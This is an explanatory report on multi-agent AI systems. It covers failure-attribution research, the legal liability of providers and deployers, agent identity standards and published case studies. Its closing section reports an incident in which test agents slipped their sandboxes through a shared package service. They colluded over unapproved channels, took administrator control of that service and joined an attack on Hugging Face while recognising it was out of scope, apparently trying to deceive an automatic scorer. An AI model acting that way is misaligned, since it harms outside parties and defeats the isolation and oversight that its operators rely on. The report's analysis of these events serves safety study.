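DeFA identified the agent and the exact step more accurately than all seven methods it was compared with. Tracing the errors seems to account for much of the gain. When Deng and colleagues kept the same suspicious steps but removed the links between them from the final judgement, accuracy on the exact step fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

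DeFA's advantage over all-at-once almost disappears if an engineer is willing to read a few steps on either side of the one identified. All-at-once came within three steps of the correct one in 68.5% of runs, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it beat DeFA on this measure by 72.8% to 69.0%. DeFA also made nearly nine model calls per log, compared with one for all-at-once.

Failures remain hard to trace in long logs. For runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. Early errors can also be harder to locate than late ones. In logs from Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues' method located 8% of the decisive errors in the first third of the run and 52% of those in the last third. An orchestrator's bad plan may have no visible effect until several agents have followed it for a long time.

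A rival system, EMFA, also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that EMFA beat the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 points on the human-designed team's logs and by 4.40 on the others. Deng and colleagues pooled the two sets of logs and did not test EMFA, so these results don't show which system is better.

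The experts' answers are uncertain. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators looked for the earliest step worth repairing in each failed run. All three chose the same step in about 74% of cases, and at least two agreed in 96%. Chen and colleagues also found that their annotators agreed less about which step was at fault than about which agent was. Some of a model's measured errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the experts.

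### Planting an error in a successful run

*Who&When Pro* (2026), the benchmark's successor, creates failures whose decisive error is known instead of relying on expert opinion. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, introduces one error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), a later attribution study that uses *Who&When Pro*, the benchmark keeps only runs in which the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs.

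Models do much better on these logs. On 300 text runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the exact step 80.3% of the time. All-at-once reached 69.7% with the same model, compared with 17.9% on Who&When. A planted error in an otherwise successful run is probably easier to spot than one among several natural mistakes, so 80% is a poor guide to how well DeFA would do on a firm's own failures. DeFA named the type of error correctly in only 41% of runs.

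An imperfect diagnosis can still help engineers improve an agent. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's explanations to a system that rewrites agents' instructions based on their earlier runs. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, the agents then scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when that system used its own analysis of failures. Justifying a penalty or a claim for compensation would require a more reliable diagnosis than suggesting better instructions does.

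### Changing one step and running the task again

DeFA and EMFA use a model to read the log and judge whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, but they don't test that judgment by running the task. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for a rerun instead. Replay methods do this by restoring the run to the chosen step, changing that step and rerunning everything after it.

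*CausalFlow* (2026) asks a model for several small corrections to a step and reruns the task with each. The step scores 1 if at least one correction turns failure into success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the original agent choose again at the same step and measures how much the chance of success changes.

The model that writes CausalFlow's corrections is told that the run failed, so it may propose something the agent had no reason to do at the time. Letting the agent choose again avoids this hindsight but can miss a systematic mistake. If the agent misreads the same tiny print every time, its new attempts will fail like the first, and on replay the step will seem to have made no difference.

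Randomness is a problem for both. Suppose a run would succeed 20% of the time from a certain point without any correction, because later agents sometimes recover by luck. If an engineer tries five corrections to a harmless step, there is about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one rerun succeeds and the step scores 1.

The remedy is to rerun the task many times with and without the change. If 4 of 20 unchanged reruns succeed and 12 of 20 changed ones do, the estimated effect is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 28 points. Testing each step of a 30-step log with 20 reruns takes 600 partial runs, which is about as much computation as 300 complete runs, since the average rerun starts halfway through.

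Replay also needs a safe copy of the environment, because a test must not order another 500 chairs. The engineer can return recorded tool results instead of calling the real tools. But if the changed agent opens a page that no agent opened in the first run, there is no recorded result to return, and the live page may have changed since.

In the tests so far, replay has improved accuracy only a little. When Chen and colleagues let their method rerun the task to check its candidates, its accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and its accuracy in identifying the agent responsible hardly changed. Replay may be more useful for producing training data. *AgenTracer* used replays and planted errors to label failed runs, then used those runs to train a small model that outperformed much larger general models on Who&When.

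### A log with two errors

In this version of the chair purchase, the manager has approved in advance any order of up to £60,000 at a supplier's list price. Each reader must attach the line from the price list that shows the price, and the orchestrator is instructed to compare that line with the reader's form. Including freight, supplier A charges £100 a chair, B £110 and C £105.

| Step | Agent | Received | Did |
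|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | The manager's request | Asked the readers for prices |
| 2 | Reader for B | B's price list, showing £110 | Reported £90 and attached the correct line |
| 3 | Orchestrator | The £90 form and the £110 line | Passed on £90 without comparing them |
| 4 | Analyst | A at £100, B at £90, C at £105 | Chose B |
| 5 | Buyer | The choice of B | Ordered 500 chairs from B |

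Supplier B invoices the firm for £55,000, £5,000 more than supplier A would have charged. If the reader had reported £110, the analyst would have chosen A. The firm would also have bought from A if the orchestrator had compared the two figures and corrected the form. Either correction alone would have prevented the loss, so each error has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

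Who&When's rule selects the earliest such error, which is the reader's at step 2. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, Chen and colleagues treat the run as recoverable until that agent misses it, so they select the orchestrator's error at step 3. Although nobody disputes what happened, a method that named the reader would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the failure traces to the orchestrator because its instructions included a comparison. Without that instruction, the answer would again be the reader. Whichever rule is used, an engineer may have a practical reason to start with the orchestrator, because a working check would catch misread prices from all three readers.

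Replay doesn't settle the question either. Changing step 2 or 3 saves the money, but so does making the analyst choose supplier A at step 4. The analyst made no mistake, since B was the cheapest on the figures it had. Someone still has to decide which of the steps that could have changed the outcome were errors.

### Errors that only matter together

Sometimes no single correction would have prevented the failure. Suppose one agent reports supplier B's price and another reports its freight charge. The true figures are £98 and £12, a total of £110 against supplier A's £100. The first agent reports £86, and the second wrongly reports that freight is free. Correcting either report alone would give B a total of £98, so B would still look cheaper than A.

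Correcting only the price or only the freight gives £98, so the analyst would still choose B. The firm avoids the loss only if both figures are right. A method that changes one step at a time would find no decisive error here.

Causal Agent Replay handles such cases with Shapley values, which come from game theory. The method averages how much each correction adds over every possible order of applying them. Here, each correction adds nothing if it comes first and saves the run if it comes second, so each gets 1/2.

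The reader and the orchestrator in the earlier log also get 1/2 each, because whichever correction comes first saves the run and the second adds nothing. The averages don't show that this run needs only one repair while the other case needs two, so an engineer has to look at the results for each combination of corrections. Ten suspicious steps have 1,024 combinations, so in practice a replay method has to test a sample.

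### Whether a single culprit exists

The benchmarks assume that one agent is responsible for each failure, so their accuracy scores can't show how often that is true. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that several steps in a log may meet *Who&When*'s definition of a decisive error, and that choosing the earliest is an annotation rule. In *Who&When Pro*, each run has a single decisive error because only one was planted. A perfect score on either benchmark would show that a method can find the labelled error.

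Some researchers no longer assume that a failure has a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several steps in a run that led to failure, each with its own explanation and a better action. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because its causes can interact.

How often an individual agent is blamed also depends on how annotators handle missing evidence. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of programming agents that work together, annotators record a coordination failure only if the agents' conversation shows one. If the only evidence is faulty code, they treat the failure as one agent's mistake. This is a reasonable way to avoid guessing, but it probably makes individual mistakes look more common than they are.

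*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that interactions between controllers can also cause accidents when every part works as designed. If nobody told the readers to report freight and the analyst compared the totals it received, no agent departed from its instructions. The log doesn't include the employee who wrote those instructions as a possible answer, so a method that must name an agent and a step will still attribute the failure to one of the agents.

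*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence fits several causes equally well. It also separates a model's proposed diagnosis from one that a person has signed. For a minor fault, the firm could keep the model's tentative label and count how often it recurs. Before holding anyone responsible for a £5,000 loss, the firm should have a person check the step the model proposed as the cause against the price list, the agents' instructions and the form they had to fill in.

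## Whom law and technical standards hold responsible

A log may show that the reader for supplier B caused a £5,000 loss, but the firm can't sue a reader agent. The laws covered here place duties on people and organizations. For example, the European Commission's *Article 3* defines the two main roles in the EU's AI Act so that only "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" can hold either one. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes Aaron Rieke, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying that US lawyers will go after the company rather than the model.

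In October 2026, The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reported that courts had largely yet to address which company or user in the chain is responsible for the loss, and that the first lawsuits over that year's incidents were only starting. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes a US Senate bill announced on 1 October 2026 that would add civil and criminal liability when agents hack other systems. The bill, which is not yet law, would also apply to the companies that build and run agents.

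### A chatbot and a search engine in court

The best-known decided case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the customer C$812.02, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

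The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case also involved one company and its own website, so it doesn't show how to divide a loss among several companies.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. A general warning to check AI output therefore seems a poor defence against a claim by a member of the public. It may work better against a business customer that accepted the warning in a contract.

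### Providers, deployers and suppliers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties according to what a company does with a system. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. If the firm buys a finished purchasing system, the seller is the provider and the firm is the deployer. If the firm builds the system for its own use, it can be both. The company that made the underlying language model has separate duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that this company may not be the agent's provider.

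The EU AI Act has no special category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing rules for AI systems and models apply to agents, though the Commission calls its views preliminary.

Many of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Buying office chairs is not a high-risk use. Under the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

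The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. A firm that gave one manager sixty approvals an hour would struggle to show that the manager had the necessary support. The duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control, so if another company hosts the reader agent, the deployer may never have that agent's logs.

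A company can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. If a firm uses its supplier-ranking software to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the European Commission's *Article 25*. The original provider must then supply documentation and technical access and disclose known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

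Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of models, tools or other components. The agreement must specify the information, access and assistance the provider needs to comply. This requirement exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines. An orchestrator that finds a new tool halfway through a task is an extreme case because nobody has time to sign an agreement with the tool's maker. A high-risk system would probably be limited to tools that are exempt or whose suppliers have already signed.

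These are duties that regulators enforce. Someone who wants compensation for a loss has to rely on a contract or another law.

### Defective software in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that companies first put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt the necessary national laws. The old rules still cover earlier products.

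The directive explicitly counts software as a product. Its recitals add that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's legal news item *EU* (2024). The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it, which could include an orchestrator that sends a reader agent its instructions.

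The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons. The damage must be death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for work. The £5,000 overpayment falls outside the directive both because the claimant is a company and because paying too much for chairs isn't one of these types of damage.

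The directive helps people with valid claims when a failure is hard to trace to one agent. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions, but they then have to do most of the work of explaining what happened inside the system.

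### California's rule on autonomous AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted by AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The rule covers the maker of an orchestrator, a company that adapts it, and the firm that uses it.

A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can offer evidence that another person or company was at fault. The maker of the orchestrator can't argue in its defense that the orchestrator made its own decision, but it can argue that another company's faulty tool caused the loss.

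The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) described the bill as largely preemptive; no court had yet tested the autonomy defence. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would risk strict liability (liability without fault) by removing arguments about foreseeability. That objection looks weak because the final text expressly keeps those arguments. In the Legislature's example, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car still has to show that the navigation company failed to test its software with reasonable care.

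TechNet also complained that the bill doesn't specify how courts should compare the fault of several developers and users. This criticism is fairer, because the bill adds no rule for dividing a loss among defendants.

### What agency law can add

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has long had rules for subagents. A subagent is a person or company that an agent appoints to do work the agent agreed to do for its client, the principal. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, an agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

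Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI agents, a chain of liability in which a purchasing company is liable to the firm for the mistakes of a reading company it hired.

The analogy is limited because the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so neither an orchestrator program nor its subagents can be agents in the legal sense. Even between companies, the rule applies only if one has agreed to act on the other's behalf and under its control. A company that only licenses software to the firm usually hasn't agreed to that. If the firm appoints the reading company directly, the purchasing company is generally not responsible for the reading company's mistakes.

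### One purchase with software from three firms

Suppose firm O makes the orchestrator, firm R makes the reader agent, and firm T makes the file tool that the reader uses. EU law applies, and all three products are recent enough to fall under the new directive. The tool returns last year's price list for supplier B, so the reader reports £90 a chair instead of £110. The firm buying the chairs orders from B and pays £5,000 more than supplier A would have charged.

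Supplier B can probably insist on its full price, because the firm authorised its buyer agent to order at list price. The firm then has to recover the £5,000 from one of the software makers. Neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive gives it a claim, so the outcome will probably depend on its contracts.

If the firm bought the whole system from O, and O promised accurate price comparisons, the firm can claim from O without showing whether R's or T's part failed. O can then try to recover the money from T. If the firm signed three separate contracts, it has to show whose product was at fault. A log that includes the tool's output would show that in this case, but other cases are harder. Even DeFA found the exact faulty step in only about half of the older benchmark's runs.

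Suppose that T's tool also deletes an employee's family photographs from a shared drive, and recovering them costs £3,000. The employee is a natural person and the photographs weren't for work, so the directive applies. If O built T's tool into its product, or agreed to the connection, O is liable for damage that the defective tool causes. T is also liable if its tool made O's product defective. The employee can claim the full £3,000 from either. R is not liable unless its reader agent was also defective.

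T has a defence if the defect came from O's design or O's instructions to T, for example if O ordered a tool that deletes each file after opening it.

The firm could be in O's position if it assembled the system, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. O's responsibility is less clear if its orchestrator found T's tool in a public registry during the task. O never chose that tool, but it designed a product that connects to tools it has never tested. Courts will have to decide whether that design amounts to consent to the connection.

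### What contracts can shift

O and T can agree in advance how to share losses. If their contract limits what T owes O to £500 and O pays the employee £3,000, O can recover only £500 from T. The employee could instead demand the full £3,000 from T despite the limit, because the directive bars companies from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person.

The same distinction applies to AI companies' terms of service. Dickinson Wright's article reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes made by the provider's AI. Such a term could leave the firm with the whole £5,000 loss if the national law governing the contract allows it, but the term wouldn't defeat the employee's claim under the directive.

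Under the directive's special rule for small software companies, O can agree by contract not to claim anything back from T if T was a small enterprise when it first sold the tool. This makes it safer for a small company to supply a component to a large one, but O then bears the full £3,000 if it compensates the employee. O would also have to pay if T were insolvent. If T's tool is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, the directive doesn't apply to T, but O can still be liable for building the tool into its product.

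An injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or should reasonably have learned, of the damage, the defect and who can be held liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, a much shorter period, and only for high-risk systems. If O deletes its logs after six months and the employee sues two years later, O may be unable to prove that T's tool was to blame.

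### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Logs help only if they identify who acted. If every agent in the chair purchase uses the manager's account, the logs of all three companies will show that the manager opened the price lists, ranked the suppliers and placed the order. The manager could then get the blame for a step that an agent took.

Naming the model isn't enough to identify an agent. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) note in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that two agents running the same release have the same model fingerprint. Each agent therefore needs its own identifier and a secret cryptographic key to prove the identifier is its own.

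#### Adopted standards

OAuth 2.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2012, lets a user give a program limited access to an online service without handing over a password. The program receives an access token, a digital pass that the service checks.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an extension the IETF published in 2020, lets a program exchange one token for another that names both the user and whoever is acting for that user. When the reader agent opens supplier B's price list, its token could name the manager as the user, the reader as the current actor and the orchestrator as an earlier actor. T's file tool could then record all three.

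The standard also allows tokens that name only the user, which it calls impersonation, so a system can follow the standard and still leave the agent out of the record. When a token does list earlier actors in the chain, the list is for information only, and a service must base its access decision on the token's main contents and the current actor. The list helps an investigator trace the delegation, but the server that issues each token has to make sure that authority narrows at each step.

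#### Drafts and consultations

The IETF has also received proposals for AI agents. Under one 2025 draft, the user would approve a particular agent by name, and the token would then identify both the user and the agent. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed, so it has no official standing.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also at an early stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. NIST asked for comments on a possible project to show how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth, to identify agents, control their access and record what they do. The paper imposes no requirements.

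#### A proposal without a central authority

OAuth tokens work across companies only if each company trusts the server that issued them. The operator of T's file tool has no reason to accept a token from an unfamiliar server. The proposal that Ramil and colleagues published in October 2026 would avoid relying on one central issuer. It combines two adopted standards from the World Wide Web Consortium, one for identifiers that an agent can create from its own key and one for digitally signed credentials. The combination is new and isn't itself a standard.

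A human owner signs a credential that names the agent, the permitted action, and a start and end time. A shared ledger lets the action through only if

- the record shows that this person owns the agent,
- the credential covers the action,
- the time limit has not passed, and
- the owner has not revoked the credential.

Ramil and colleagues prove that the ledger enforces these conditions as long as fewer than a third of the computers running it are faulty or hostile. They don't report building or testing the system.

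The proposal also includes a check for whether someone has secretly replaced an agent's model, which compares the agent's current behaviour with its past record. In a worked example, an agent's response time is normally 200 milliseconds, with a tolerance of 45 milliseconds. A rise to 280 triggers an alert, but a rise to 230 doesn't, so a replacement that behaves similarly enough would go unnoticed.

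The formal rule covers delegation from a human to an agent but not from one agent to another, which is its main gap for a multi-agent system. The manager could authorize the orchestrator, but the orchestrator would have no defined way to pass part of that authority to a reader agent.

Large transactions would also take longer. In the example, each one waits about 13 minutes so that the owner has time to revoke it. The same wait would extend the 23-minute chair purchase to 36 minutes, which may be acceptable for a £55,000 order.

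A signed credential shows who authorized an agent, but liability depends on the law and on what went wrong. In the case of the deleted photographs, the credential would name the manager who started the purchase, but the employee's claim under the directive would be against O and T. Ramil and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that their records can prove who is liable. They do accept that their system can't make anyone pay more than a deposit locked in advance.

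## What reports from working systems and incidents show

Companies that run teams of agents sometimes publish accounts of how the teams performed and what went wrong. The jobs are often much larger than those in the experiments, and the agents work on real files and networks. But each company chooses which jobs to describe and rarely gives the same job to a single agent for comparison.

### Anthropic's research system

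In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a Claude Opus 4 agent leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing the work among subagents, while the single agent ran one search at a time and failed.

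If 90.2% is a relative gain and the highest possible score was 100%, the single agent scored at most 100/1.902, or about 53%. A team therefore had plenty of failures to correct.

The team probably also used much more computation. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) puts the ratio at 3.75 to 1. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens. In experiments with equal budgets, a single agent usually did about as well as a team. Anthropic argues that a single agent can't use as many tokens as a team because they wouldn't fit in its context. This argument is weaker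 now than it was in 2025 because contexts are longer.

Anthropic also cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries by running three to five subagents in parallel and having each make three or more tool calls at once. A 90% cut is a tenfold speedup, and five subagents can speed up a fixed amount of work at most fivefold, so parallel tool calls must have provided at least another factor of two in the best case. The 90% doesn't measure what the extra agents contributed, because the comparison was with Anthropic's early agents, which searched in sequence, and a single agent can also make parallel tool calls.

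Anthropic's early agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic then added rules to the lead agent's instructions: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. It also found that a small change to the lead agent could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved.

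These figures are out of date because Anthropic has replaced all the models involved. But the extra cost has not clearly fallen. Lyu and colleagues found that teams of 2026 models still cost about three times as much as one agent.

### Cognition's objection, and its revision

The day before Anthropic's post, Yan (2025), a developer at Cognition, the company that makes the programming agent Devin, published nearly opposite advice in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Yan imagines a system that has to copy the game Flappy Bird. The subagent building the background misunderstands its task and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., while another makes a bird that moves differently from the one in the original. The last agent has to combine two parts that don't fit.

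Giving both subagents the whole request might prevent the misunderstanding, but their styles could still clash because neither sees the other's work. Yan argues that every action contains unstated decisions. In the chair purchase, one reader might record prices with tax and another without, while both follow their instructions. He recommended a single agent working in sequence, with a second model to summarize the history on very long jobs.

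The two companies partly agreed. Anthropic's subagents only searched and reported, and Anthropic considered most programming tasks a poor fit for teams of agents. Yan objected mainly to agents that make things in parallel.

*Multi-Agents* (Yan, April 2026) reports that teams of agents now work at Cognition if only one agent writes and the others advise or criticize. In the simplest version, Devin writes code and a second agent reviews it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, and about 58% of the bugs are severe, such as logic errors and security weaknesses. Devin then uses what it knows of the user's request to decide which findings to act on.

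The reviewer works best without any of Devin's context, although Yan had advised agents to share as much context as possible. After hours of work, Devin's context is full of old commands and failed attempts, and models make worse decisions as their context grows. A reviewer that sees only the changed code also has to work out what the code is for, so it may question something insecure that the user asked for.

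The bug counts show that a second review is useful, but not that a second agent has to do it. Yan doesn't report the number of false alarms or compare the results with those of a single agent that clears its context before checking its own work. In Lyu and colleagues' atlas test, a single agent achieved most of the team's advantage when it was told to check more thoroughly. Yan also acknowledges that several rounds of review take time.

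Cognition let a small, fast model consult a more capable one on hard problems, but the small model was bad at judging when to ask for help and what to ask. Pairing two leading models worked better. Cognition also uses manager agents to divide large jobs among other copies of Devin, its coding agent. At first, these managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and acted as if the other agents had the same information they did.

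Yan calls large networks of agents that negotiate with each other "mostly a distraction". Larger self-organizing teams scored higher in the *Agensh* experiment, which seems to contradict him, but those scores came from automatic tests. Yan points out that the most impressive demonstrations, such as building a web browser or a compiler, also have a simple measure of success, which most software lacks.

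### Four subagents in one session

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) reports running times from a software engineer's use of Claude Code to reorganize part of a program. Claude Code started four subagents together. Three took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes. Running these three in sequence would have taken about 25 minutes, so running them together saved about half the time. The fourth was still running when the others had finished, so the whole batch took longer than 12 minutes.

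While the subagents worked, the orchestrator suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. The tool returned one subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, instead of a short summary. A second check did the same. The transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context for the rest of the session, competing with the information it needed. The formula T(n) includes a fixed time for the orchestrator to handle each report, but it doesn't account for reports that make later decisions worse.

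Garg asked the orchestrator to assess its own delegation, and it said the status checks had used more tokens than the subagents' duplicated work. He had no token counts for individual calls, so he treats this as a hypothesis.

Two of the subagents had worked on the same part of the program, and each had to learn how it was built before starting. Garg now prefers to keep tasks that require the same knowledge together, even when they involve different files. His other rules are to start two to four subagents at a time, avoid fetching a full transcript to answer a simple question, and forbid commands that affect the whole project while several agents are writing. He developed these rules with Claude Sonnet 5 and doesn't claim that they suit other models.

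He also considered requiring his approval before the orchestrator started any subagents. He dropped the idea because he had no evidence that bad plans were getting through, and he expected to start approving the requests automatically.

### Porting Bun

The port of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, was a much larger job. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Bun's creator used agents to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. He ran about 50 Claude Code workflows over 11 days in May 2026.

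Sumner and Claude began with about three hours of discussion, which produced a guide to translating each pattern. The guide already contained many decisions that agents might have made differently, which dealt with Yan's objection in advance. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with each other. One agent used a command that sets aside every unsaved change in the project, another restored such changes, and a third discarded them. One of Garg's subagents had also used the first two commands, but did no damage. The disk was too small to give each agent its own copy of the project, so Sumner made four copies, put 16 agents on each, and had the workflow instruct all 64 never to use such commands.

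That limit was an instruction, with no mention of software to enforce it, and the instruction was enough for the work to continue. The agents had no reason to break it, since the forbidden commands didn't help them translate a file.

At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute. Two reviewers, each with its own context, checked every change for faults, and another agent fixed them. In one case, the new code compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. A reviewer caught the mistake after seeing only the change, not the reasoning behind it.

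The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the agents wrote the code in about two days, then fixed roughly 1,600 compiler errors in about 12 hours. The rest of the 11 days went to getting Bun's commands and tests to work and cleaning up. As Amdahl's law implies, even if the agents had written the code instantly, the port would still have taken about nine days.

One engineer could supervise this process but could not have read the more than a million lines that the port added, which would take about 1,700 hours at ten lines a minute. Sumner was responsible for the process and relied on the reviewers and Bun's existing tests to check the result. Those tests contain about a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. When he found a fault, he had Claude change the workflow that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. A firm without such tests would have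 much less reason to trust code that nobody had read.

Sumner estimates that the port would have taken a small team of engineers a full year, but nobody ran the same port with one agent for comparison. He discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he used an Anthropic model before its release. He began the port as a week-long trial that he didn't expect to work, and he probably would not have written such a detailed article if it had failed.

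Some outside evidence suggests that the port works. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, searched an installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files, including files from Bun. Anthropic was therefore already distributing the ported version to its users in July. This shows that Anthropic was confident enough to release it, but not how many new faults the port introduced.

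### Isolated agents that found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program and must build a working attack that exploits one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything outside.

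About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

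The agents were assumed to be separate, but the separation wasn't enforced. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each agent had its own sandbox, but the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents could read what others wrote there. In May, agents in training used a shared login to leave notes for each other in the service, which didn't require breaking into anything. OpenAI removed the login from new work in early July, but agents found another way to leave messages in the same service. Parisel's map of agents' effective powers would have included an arrow between these agents.

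One of these agents took on the role of orchestrator, although no designer had assigned it. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this one. It also appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents whose budgets were nearly used up to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the group useful information.

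This delegation was unauthorized. OpenAI had told each agent to use only the specified weakness, and no agent had the right to change that instruction for another. Still, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, but were inclined to help their peers and thought the findings would be useful.

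Few of the agents used the message board: no more than 6%, if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. Most of those that did had a task they couldn't complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to use the board.

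In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that companies would soon train models to coordinate instead of writing detailed instructions for each role. OpenAI does this with an official tool for messages between agents, and it believes the models' habit of cooperating then spread to channels it had never approved. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

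The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive a scorer. Removing the impossible tasks would take away much of the motive in either case.

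### The warning signs

OpenAI's report contains several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the package service |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test whose agents were using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
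| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in the research environment | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it with the Hugging Face attack the next day |

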